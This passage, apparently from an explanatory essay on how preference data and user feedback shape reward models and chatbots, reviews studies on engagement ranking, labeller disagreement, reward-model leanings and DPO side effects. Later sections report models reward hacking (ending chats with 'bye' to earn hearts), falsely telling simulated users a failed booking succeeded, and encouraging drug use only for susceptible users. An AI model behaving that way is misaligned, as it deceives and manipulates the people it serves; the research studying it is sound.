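Suppose two equally good replies would each have scored 40, but an early upvote lifts the later one to 50. The pair now passes the time rule, although readers judging for themselves would have had no preference. The Stanford researchers acknowledge this problem and say that models trained on their data may not predict how people would vote if they couldn't see the scores.

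How much harm this does depends on where the early votes come from. If they are random, they are unrelated to what a reply says, so across hundreds of thousands of pairs they mostly add noise. A model would learn more slowly but wouldn't learn the wrong thing. If early voters share a taste, for example for jokes, herding makes that taste look like the view of the whole forum. We can't tell from either experiment which is more common, because the researchers assigned the votes at random.

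### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies often rank posts by *engagement*, the likes, replies, clicks and viewing time they expect each post to receive. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a list of the newest tweets. The ranking algorithm showed people more tweets that were emotionally charged or hostile towards the other political side. Users said such tweets made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

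People evidently react to things they don't want to see more of. A furious reply to an insulting tweet is a sign of interest, but a model trained to predict whether people will reply isn't trained to distinguish it from a friendly one. Ranking tweets by these predictions also affects later data. If more people see angry tweets, those tweets can collect more reactions, and the next model trained on these reactions may overestimate how much people want to see them.

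Milli and colleagues also explored what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. Users would see less anger and hostility, but they might also see more tweets that agree with what they already think. Stated preferences therefore have a bias of their own, at least if we want people to encounter opposing views.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explain how engagement and welfare can diverge. In their model of media use, people have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment may differ from what they want on reflection, and the platform has data only on what they do.

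In a simplified example, opening a video app is worth 6 units to someone because she sees news from her friends, but each video she watches subtracts 1 unit by taking time she would rather spend on something else. On impulse she watches two videos and then stops, so the visit is worth 4 to her. The company then makes the videos harder to resist. When she watches five, the visit is worth only 1. When she watches ten, it is worth −4, and she deletes the app. The company's data show her viewing rise from two to five to ten videos, which looks like growing enthusiasm, and then drop to zero.

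*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* describes this pattern of rising engagement followed by a sudden exit. It concludes, however, that some changes to content increase both engagement and happiness, while others increase one and reduce the other. Engagement data alone may not show which kind of change a company has made.

One objection is that this way of thinking treats what people want on reflection as what they really want. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised behavioural economists for assuming that beneath people's impulses there is a rational agent with consistent preferences. Someone may enjoy an evening of silly videos and regret it the next morning, and it isn't obvious why the morning's judgement should count for more. People may also say in a survey that they want serious news because that answer sounds better. As Armstrong and Mindermann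 argued, we can't tell from behaviour which choices are mistakes without some assumption about what counts as one.

However, some evidence that people act on impulse doesn't depend on survey answers. In 2022 Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song reported an experiment in which people could set limits on their own future phone use. Many did, and this substantially reduced their use. The researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their economic model, but setting a limit is also a choice, and it conflicts with the choices people would otherwise make later. Behavioural data could therefore reveal considered preferences better if they included such limits, along with unfollowed accounts and deleted apps.

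### Models that predict the next action

Older recommendation systems typically find candidate items and then estimate how likely the user is to click on each one. *Generative recommenders* instead treat a person's history, such as the last few hundred videos she watched, as a sequence and learn to predict the next item with the same loss that language models use for the next token.

In 2025 Jiaxin Deng and colleagues at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, described a system of this kind called OneRec. It represents each video as a short series of tokens, some of which similar videos share, and generates a whole list of videos for the user's next session. Kuaishou trained OneRec on sessions the company considered good, for instance because the user watched for a long time or liked or shared something.

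The researchers then trained OneRec with DPO. A chatbot developer can show a person two answers to the same prompt, but a video app can usually show a user only one list at a time, so nobody knows how the user would have reacted to a different one. Deng and colleagues therefore had OneRec generate several lists and scored them with a reward model trained on users' past behaviour. The highest- and lowest-scoring lists became the preferred and rejected answers. When Kuaishou tested the system on real users, watch time rose by 1.6%. This is a meaningful gain for a large company, but watch time doesn't measure whether users were better off.

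An action log usually belongs to an identifiable account, so the model can use a person's past choices instead of guessing what kind of writer produced a paragraph, as it would with text. Past choices can be strong clues to future ones, as in the earlier refund example. But a log records only actions, not the reasons people often give in writing.

A log also depends on what the previous system chose to display. Writers can mention any airline they like, but viewers can only watch videos that the app offers or that they think to search for. The chance that a video appears next in someone's history is roughly

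P(watched next) = P(shown) × P(watched | shown)

A model that learns only the left-hand side will partly copy the old recommender's choices. This is the same problem as position bias, and companies can reduce it in the same way, by showing some items at random and recording how often they showed each one.

The two kinds of model have begun to merge. Also in 2025, Google researchers described PLUM, which further trains a pretrained language model on YouTube videos and viewing histories. The pretraining text of such a model probably includes many complaints from people who stay up too late watching videos, but training on viewing histories still rewards the model for predicting that they will watch another.

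## Whose preferences does a reward model learn?

Votes and viewing times are by-products of things people were doing anyway. Developers can also pay people to compare a model's answers, which lets them choose the questions, the instructions and the people. A reward model trained on comparisons may reflect more than those people's preferences, because developers build it from a language model that already has leanings, and in some recent datasets other models chose most of the preferred answers.

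### Who compares the answers?

Usually, a labeller reads a request and two answers, then marks the better one. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers on the subject, including 50 that used feedback to steer large language models. Some researchers showed labellers four answers at once, or as many as nine. Most researchers did not let labellers say that none of the answers was good.

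Some teams wrote detailed guidelines to make the comparisons as unambiguous as possible, while others let labellers interpret words like "helpful" for themselves. When labellers follow detailed guidelines, the reward model partly learns the preferences of whoever wrote them.

In most of the papers, according to Kirk and colleagues, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model. Twenty people provided 80% of the feedback for an assistant that Anthropic described in 2022. Five people provided half of the feedback for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. The typical labeller was an English-speaking American aged 25 to 34 with a Master's degree. But only nine of the 50 papers documented their labellers well, so we know little about the labellers in the other 41.

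Labellers often disagree. In 2022 OpenAI reported that the labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Suppose that all comparisons are equally hard, and that each labeller independently picks the more popular answer with probability p. Then

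agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If labellers share the same preferences but make independent mistakes, an agreement rate of 73% implies that each picks the better response about 84% of the time, and a rate of 63% implies about 75%. But labellers would also agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Collecting more labels would average out the mistakes in the first case, but it wouldn't remove the disagreement in the second, because people want different things. We can't tell which case applies from a dataset with one label per pair.

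### What makes an answer win?

Labellers respond to more than accuracy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed about 15,000 of the company's comparisons, in each of which a labeller had chosen between two answers. They used GPT-4 to describe how the answers differed and a statistical model to estimate how much each difference affected the choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. Other things being equal, it raised an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to roughly 56%.

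Reinforcement learning can turn this slight tendency among labellers into a strong one in the model. Under Bradley-Terry, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. If the penalty β is 0.1, the formula for the best model multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(2.4), or about 11. The analysis was correlational, though, so agreeable answers may also have been better in ways that GPT-4's descriptions missed.

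Reward models can also favour long answers and certain styles more than people do. In 2025 Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate their length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Reward models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and their choices differed from people's in about 40%. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences.

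One explanation is that a model learns whichever feature is easiest to use. Suppose people prefer answers with more correct detail, and these answers tend to be longer. A model can predict many of people's choices from length alone, and will then give high scores to padding. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in DPO, where any feature that predicts the preferred answer can lower the loss, even if people's preferences don't depend on it. Ettinger and colleagues noticed that their methods for producing preference data often favoured wordy answers, and tried to counteract this for Olmo 3.

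Familiar wording also seems to help. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. People tended to rate an answer as more helpful if a base model found it more probable. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an extra term in the reward:

reward = quality + α × ln P(answer under the base model)

Putting this reward into the formula for reinforcement learning raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose α is half of β, and a base model gives one of two equally good jokes four times the probability of the other. After training, the first joke is 4^1.5, or eight, times as likely as the second. This could help explain why chatbots repeat the same few jokes. However, equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Base models also tend to assign higher probability to clear and fluent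 sentences, so people may have been rewarding clarity instead of familiarity.

### Which values do the datasets contain?

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for human values in the text of three training datasets. They drew up seven categories from articles in philosophy and related journals, then assigned one category to each of 6,501 items from HH-RLHF, a public collection of Anthropic's comparisons.

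| Value | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

The five researchers who assigned the labels agreed closely on a trial set of 200 items. They then trained a classifier and ran it on all of HH-RLHF, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, and Alpaca GPT-4-LLM, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. Information seeking and knowledge were the most common values in all three. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and found that 84% were right.

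These figures describe what the texts are about, but not which values the labellers favoured. Obi and colleagues included both preferred and rejected answers from HH-RLHF, so a compassionate answer counted towards empathy even if the labeller had rejected it. For WebGPT, they used only one answer from each pair. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each item, which in a long conversation might cover little beyond the user's first question.

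"Information seeking" may therefore mostly reflect that people ask chatbots for information. Justice could strongly affect a reward model despite its 3% share, if labellers consistently preferred one side when it came up. To find out what a reward model learns from the labels, we need to compare the preferred answers with the rejected ones, or test the finished model.

### Love and freedom

A researcher can have a reward model score every possible one-token answer to a prompt. In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues did this for the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

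They then tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 prompts. Half the prompts were about the best thing in the world and half about the worst. For most of the analysis, they ranked words from psychological dictionaries instead of the whole vocabulary. One dictionary lists words for *agency*, which concerns individual goals ("success", "ability"), and *communion*, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

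When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which shows that the models weren't just giving some words high scores whatever the question. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

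Both families still had more communion words than agency words among their highest-scoring tokens, so the Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones. On average, the top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

A second dictionary covered five moral themes. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect which words the models tend to score highly more than what the models value.

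The ten models came from only five developers, so they are not ten independent tests. The 54 prompts reword just two questions, for example by changing "greatest" to "best" or "ever" to "of all time". This is evidence that the result holds when the questions are reworded, but not that it would appear in advice about a job or a divorce.

### Subtracting one model from another

Christian and colleagues next looked for the same split between agency and communion in the language models themselves, by measuring the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns. They found it in the base models as well as the instruction-tuned versions (those trained to follow requests), so the split existed before post-training.

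They also calculated which reward would turn one model into the other. The derivation starts from the goal of reinforcement learning with a penalty, which is to maximise

average reward − β × average of ln(new probability / old probability)

Both averages are over the new model's answers, and the second is called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires the quantity

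reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability)

to be the same for every answer to a given prompt. The reward is therefore β × ln(new probability / old probability) plus a constant for the prompt, which is the implicit reward from DPO. DPO compares a model with its own earlier version, but the formula doesn't require one model to have come from the other. We can treat Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one. The result is the implicit reward that would make Gemma answer like Llama, although nobody trained either model that way.

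Very rare tokens can distort a ranking by log-ratio. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.61. If a meaningless fragment has a probability of 10⁻¹² in Gemma and 10⁻⁹ in Llama, its log-ratio is 6.91, so it would rank far above "Freedom" even though both models would almost never write it.

Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the *mixture-weighted log-ratio*:

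score = ½ × (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. "Freedom" now scores 0.3 × 1.61, or 0.48, while the fragment scores about 0.0000000035. The weighted score picks out the differences that people would notice in the models' answers, but it is no longer the reward from the derivation.

To check the method, they trained a version of Gemma to answer such prompts with ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". When the chat format matched, all ten words appeared at the top of the list. Some other measures also passed this test, but the mixture-weighted score had the advantage of giving the same ranking in reverse when the two models were swapped.

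In a comparison of the ordinary instruction-tuned models, "Freedom" scored highest among 85,517 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, just above a marker for bold text. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of various sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size. The difference is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of two small models.

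Single tokens can be misleading, though. Llama's side of the list also included "Friend", which suggests communion, and "Un", which could be the start of "Unconditional love".

### Can more comparisons remove the difference?

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B to see how preference training affects these leanings. They used the same settings and data for both, and repeated the experiment with two preference datasets and different numbers of comparisons.

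When the models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the first dataset, the gap between them narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. As the two models moved towards each other, the Gemma-based model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to rank "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

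More data helped offset the gap between Llama and Gemma, and the choice of dataset made little difference. About 100,000 comparisons seemed to be enough, but this is a rough figure from a few training runs with small models. The training also adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may preserve more of the original model than full training would.

There were two exceptions. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and still differed from the Llama-based one at the largest amount of data tested. Another developer's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 comparisons. That developer's training technique preserves the original model's ability to write text, and may also have preserved its leanings.

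One likely reason for the persistence is that most comparisons provide no evidence about how "love" should rank against "freedom". If a labeller prefers a clear explanation of a refund to a confusing one, that choice is compatible with any ranking of the two words. Training only has to change the scores that the comparisons contradict, so the reward model can otherwise keep what it inherited.

Christian and colleagues measured the scores of reward models, but did not use those models to train chatbots and compare the results. Their findings therefore don't show that a chatbot trained with a Llama-based reward model would give more individualistic advice. They cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but most chatbot replies are much longer.

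### Telling a friend about a bad cake

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, came closer to measuring an assistant's behaviour. They used a politeness experiment that psychologists had already run with people. In it, someone bakes a cake and asks a knowledgeable friend how it tasted. The model is given the number of stars out of five that the friend would give the cake, and chooses from eight options what the friend would say, such as that it was amazing or that it wasn't amazing.

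The psychologists' theory is that the speaker balances three goals:

value of a remark = a × information + b × kindness + c × impression

Information is how well the remark reveals the true opinion, and kindness is how good it makes the listener feel. Impression is how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. Calling a one-star cake "not amazing" is useful because it hints at the truth and shows tact. The researchers found the weights a, b and c that best explained each model's choices. This is inverse reinforcement learning again, but with the possible goals specified in advance.

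The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of two datasets, using either DPO or reinforcement learning, which gave eight combinations. The datasets were HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, which contains synthetic feedback that emphasises following instructions, truthfulness and honesty.

The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information and HH-RLHF to more weight on kindness, as one might expect from their contents. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama throughout, whichever dataset or method the researchers used. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model may matter more than the feedback dataset or training method.

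This resembles the gap between the reward models, but it is weaker evidence about pretraining because both starting models had already gone through their developers' post-training, which may have made one more tactful than the other. The training was also only a single pass through each dataset, and longer training might have given the feedback more influence.

ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 and one of the ten that Christian and colleagues tested, scored the reinforcement learning runs. Murthy and colleagues note that its developers had trained it on parts of the same two datasets, which could make DPO and reinforcement learning look more alike. ArmoRM might also have passed some of Llama's leanings on to Qwen. After reinforcement learning, all four combinations of model and dataset had a similar balance between appearing honest and appearing kind, whereas after DPO, Qwen presented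 itself as almost entirely honest and Llama remained more balanced. Repeating the runs with a Qwen-based reward model would show whether ArmoRM contributed to this difference.

### What can preference pairs teach by accident?

Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs contrast a response from a large model with one from a small model, so a model trained on them can learn any habit that distinguishes the two. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) warns that this pairing can build unwanted preferences for length, formatting or style into the whole dataset.

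Suppose the large model's answer is always the preferred one, and that the large model uses a table in 70% of its answers and the small one in 20%, independently of each other. Only the preferred answer has a table in 56% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 6%. If we choose the answer with a table in those pairs and guess at random in the remaining 38%, we pick the preferred answer 75% of the time. The model being trained may then learn to use tables where nobody wants them.

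In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used Dolci, the open preference data behind Olmo 3, to try to predict such effects before training. Their main tool was a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept. They compared how often each group of features appeared in preferred and rejected answers, and predicted that training would strengthen the groups that were more common in preferred answers.

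They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and measured what changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed across the dataset. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. The test prompts came from the same dataset, so the method may be less accurate for other kinds of requests.

Most seriously, DPO made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, even though it raised benchmark scores. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) reports both effects for Olmo. In some pairs, the preferred answer went along with a dangerous request presented as fiction, while the rejected one refused. DPO also reduced refusals of harmless requests, so it seems to have made the models more compliant in general.

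Other effects were too specific for ordinary tests to reveal. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the trained model praised users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics, although its overall level of flattery hardly changed. It also added more links when users asked for help with sensitive subjects, and nearly all of them were invented. One group of pairs favoured stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which probably no developer meant to teach. The preferred answer described the scene in detail, while the rejected one declined to.

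Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* gives more direct evidence that particular preference pairs cause harmful compliance. Researchers used a probe to find the pairs responsible for a rise in OLMo 2 7B's compliance with certain harmful requests during DPO. Removing those pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their preferred and rejected answers instead reduced it by 78%.

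Some habits are harder to trace to a source. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes experiments on Olmo 3's imitation data, in which many broad behaviours reappeared even when researchers trained the model only on coding or reasoning examples. The researchers suspect that training shifts the model into a general assistant-like mode that brings these behaviours with it. Refusal was the main exception, which may be why the safety problem was comparatively easy to trace. Preference pairs may also have different effects from imitation data, as they did in the attempts to calm Gemma.

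Bhalla and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the fan fiction. After they filtered out the relevant preference pairs, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. The earlier imitation data contained far more of these stories, so other pairs may have strengthened a tendency the model already had.

For the safety problem, the most reliable repair was to change the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × concept score

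The concept score measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and λ sets the size of the correction. The correction increased refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, while keeping much of the improvement in benchmark scores. Repairs for narrower problems were less successful, and of the four that the researchers tested, only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Goodfire is building these techniques into a product, so independent tests would be useful.

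The researchers could also reverse the correction to strengthen a trait, and they made one model much more playful than the preference pairs alone had made it. Someone has to decide which traits to strengthen or remove, so the corrected reward includes that person's preferences too, even if they never compared any answers.

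## What happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' reactions?

Unlike a paid labeller, who judges answers to other people's requests, a chatbot's user asked the question herself and may later find out whether the answer worked. Suppose a passenger asks a chatbot how to get compensation for a cancelled flight. She might press thumbs-up, copy the answer, request a new one, or rephrase the question. She might write "thanks" or "that form is for hotel bookings", or mention that she missed her father's funeral. The company can log all of this without asking her for anything extra.

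Most of these traces are ambiguous. She may copy an answer to use it, or to show a friend how bad it is. If she leaves after one reply, she may have got what she needed or given up. The remark about the funeral shows a lot about how she feels, but not whether the answer was good.

### How often do users react?

Few chatbot users press a feedback button. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to an answer.

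Written reactions are more common, but mostly critical. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It classed 82% as expressing no clear view of the previous answer, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats with 25 models, and found feedback in 77 of them. They counted 101 instances, including 37 rephrased requests and only 9 cases of praise. This imbalance makes sense, because users may get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but not by thanking it.

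Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found feedback at a much higher rate, in the second message of 30 out of 34 sampled WildChat conversations. The sample is small, but the difference probably has more to do with how each study defined feedback. Liu and colleagues counted rephrased requests and requests for missing details, whereas Peng and colleagues used a classifier to find explicit opinions.

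Openly emotional conversations make up a small share of use. In September 2025, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, reported that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were about games and role-play. Earlier that year, Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic classified 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective, meaning that people sought things like emotional support, personal advice or companionship. Even a small share can be many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people if it had 800 million weekly users.

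### Finding feedback in ordinary replies

A million chats are too many for people to read, so researchers use language models to find the feedback in them. In 2024 Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the model Mixtral descriptions of five kinds of feedback: rephrasing a request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, asking for something the answer left out, and praise. They instructed it to quote the user's words and name the kind of feedback. A program then discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the user's messages.

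In the conversations the researchers had read themselves, Mixtral found 58 of the 101 real instances of feedback. It flagged 134 passages in total, so more than half were wrong. The descriptions still helped: when the researchers simply asked for signs of satisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages, none of which matched the ones they had found. Liu and colleagues later used GPT-4o-mini to label every message in a conversation, and it found only 36% of the feedback.

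Some of these errors are matters of interpretation. After a chatbot explained how it worked, one user asked whether he could make it on his own computer. Mixtral classified this as a complaint about a missing detail, and the human annotator classified it as a new question. Researchers also disagree about what follow-up questions mean. Don-Yehiya and colleagues classed requests for clarification as mildly negative reactions, while Peng and colleagues counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of positive engagement. If our passenger asks, "Does that apply to connecting flights too?", one method might record her question as negative feedback and the other as positive feedback.

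Even when a model identifies feedback correctly, the feedback may reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that many of the LMSYS users who praised an answer were trying to *jailbreak* the model (get it to break its safety rules) and were encouraging it to continue. Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request.

Peng and colleagues found 572 such complaints and corrected their labels before training a reward model on about 186,000 reactions. In a test where refusing was the right choice, the reward model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time. The corrections affected only about 0.3% of the data, but without them this fell to 28.5%. But when the request was harmless, the model trained with the corrections preferred the helpful answer 72% of the time, compared with 97% for the model trained without them.

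A complaint may also apply to only one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong, and the next person who asks may want bacon. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model filter out such feedback. The model judged only 47.9% of the real feedback relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

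### Do the replies make a better model?

In a 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a base model, on about 8,400 examples of answers that users had praised. GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above the base model's 78% of the time. When they instead trained the base model on the same number of randomly chosen chats, the figure was 75%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to answer like a chatbot rather than from the praise.

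Liu and colleagues tried to use the content of complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes only the original request. They then trained smaller models to give the new answers. With WildChat data, Mistral scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, when GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaints, and 5.8 when it had not. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, Mistral scored lower with the complaints (31.8) than without them (51.7). Training on new answers to randomly chosen requests gave a still higher WildBench score of 56.2.

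One explanation they suggest is that the complaints taught the models to guess at unspoken wishes. If a user asks for a chart and then complains that the axis has no label, a model trained to add the label straight away learns to go beyond the request. This may help with a vague question but get in the way when someone has specified exactly what they want.

In their 2026 reply, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful and that the usual tests miss its value. They had models revise answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions, without seeing the complaint, in cases where only the revision made with feedback had resolved it. It preferred that revision just 34% of the time.

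Another model judged whether a revision had resolved the complaint, and this is the study's weak point. On real conversations, the model's agreement with a human annotator was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). It also checked each revision against the complaint, which favours revisions written with the complaint in view.

Their other experiment is more convincing because they planted the errors themselves and so knew what needed fixing. Agreement with the human annotator was much higher, at 0.81. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors with no feedback, 89.7% when told only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, and 95.6% when told how to fix them. When only the revision made with feedback was right, the judge preferred it 54.6% of the time. These results make it plausible that automatic judges undervalue feedback,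 but the models only revised answers and were not trained further.

A newer method avoids sorting feedback into categories. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare the probability a model gives to each token of an answer with the probability it would have given had it already seen the user's next message:

signal for a token = ln [P(token | conversation, next message) / P(token | conversation)]

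Suppose a model begins an answer with "Sorry", having given that word a probability of 0.4, and the user replies, "Just give me the link." Given that reply as context, the model might assign "Sorry" a probability of 0.1. The training signal is ln(0.1/0.4), or about −1.39, so training makes "Sorry" less likely. The signal is like DPO's implicit reward, except that the same model supplies both probabilities.

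Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers, Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, and the other three models gained between 0.9 and 2.6 points. Qwen3-4B's score on a set of hard mathematics and programming problems fell slightly, from 9.0% to 7.8%. The researchers also show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward of whichever user is talking. This is good when the user wants a link, but less so when she wants to be told that her business plan has no flaws.

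### Training for hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta tested training on approval with real users. They chose Love reactions as the measure of approval, partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. This is only a correlation, and someone who enjoys chatbots is likely to do both.

They trained a reward model on a million answers, 10% of which had received a heart, to predict whether an answer would get one. Answers without a heart counted as negative examples, although most users who are happy with an answer don't react to it. The reward model predicted averages well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from real users.

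Next they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and set the weight for hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered about a million prompts from users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
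| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million answers. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person may send many.

The "bye" column shows reward hacking. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one, and the model learned to end chats. With the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

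The new tone was more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In one example, a user tells the chatbot that their day is going badly. The original model ends its reply by asking what is on their mind. An answer that scored higher for hearts says that tough times are temporary and starts listing resources. A distressed person may well find this comforting, but the conversation can more easily end before the chatbot learns what is wrong.

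### Learning which users to please

Meta's model became more cheerful with everyone, but a model can earn still more approval by treating some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations that another language model had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as a user might.

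In one task, users asked for help booking something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and some of them gave better ratings if the model encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

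A small calculation shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose these invented percentages of users approve of each policy:

| Policy | Most users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for susceptible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The average rating is highest when the chatbot encourages only the susceptible users, while encouraging everyone would lower it sharply. The average rises by only 1.2 points, so a company that looked only at overall approval would see a small improvement and nothing alarming.

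Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change too. Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it sometimes improved the model's scores on these tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and started talking users out of the trip instead, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

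No real person took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected approval and welfare to conflict. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often real users would reward harmful encouragement. It does show that a model can learn to single out a small group without anyone intending it, if the group's ratings differ from other users' and something in the conversation identifies its members.

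### The GPT-4o update

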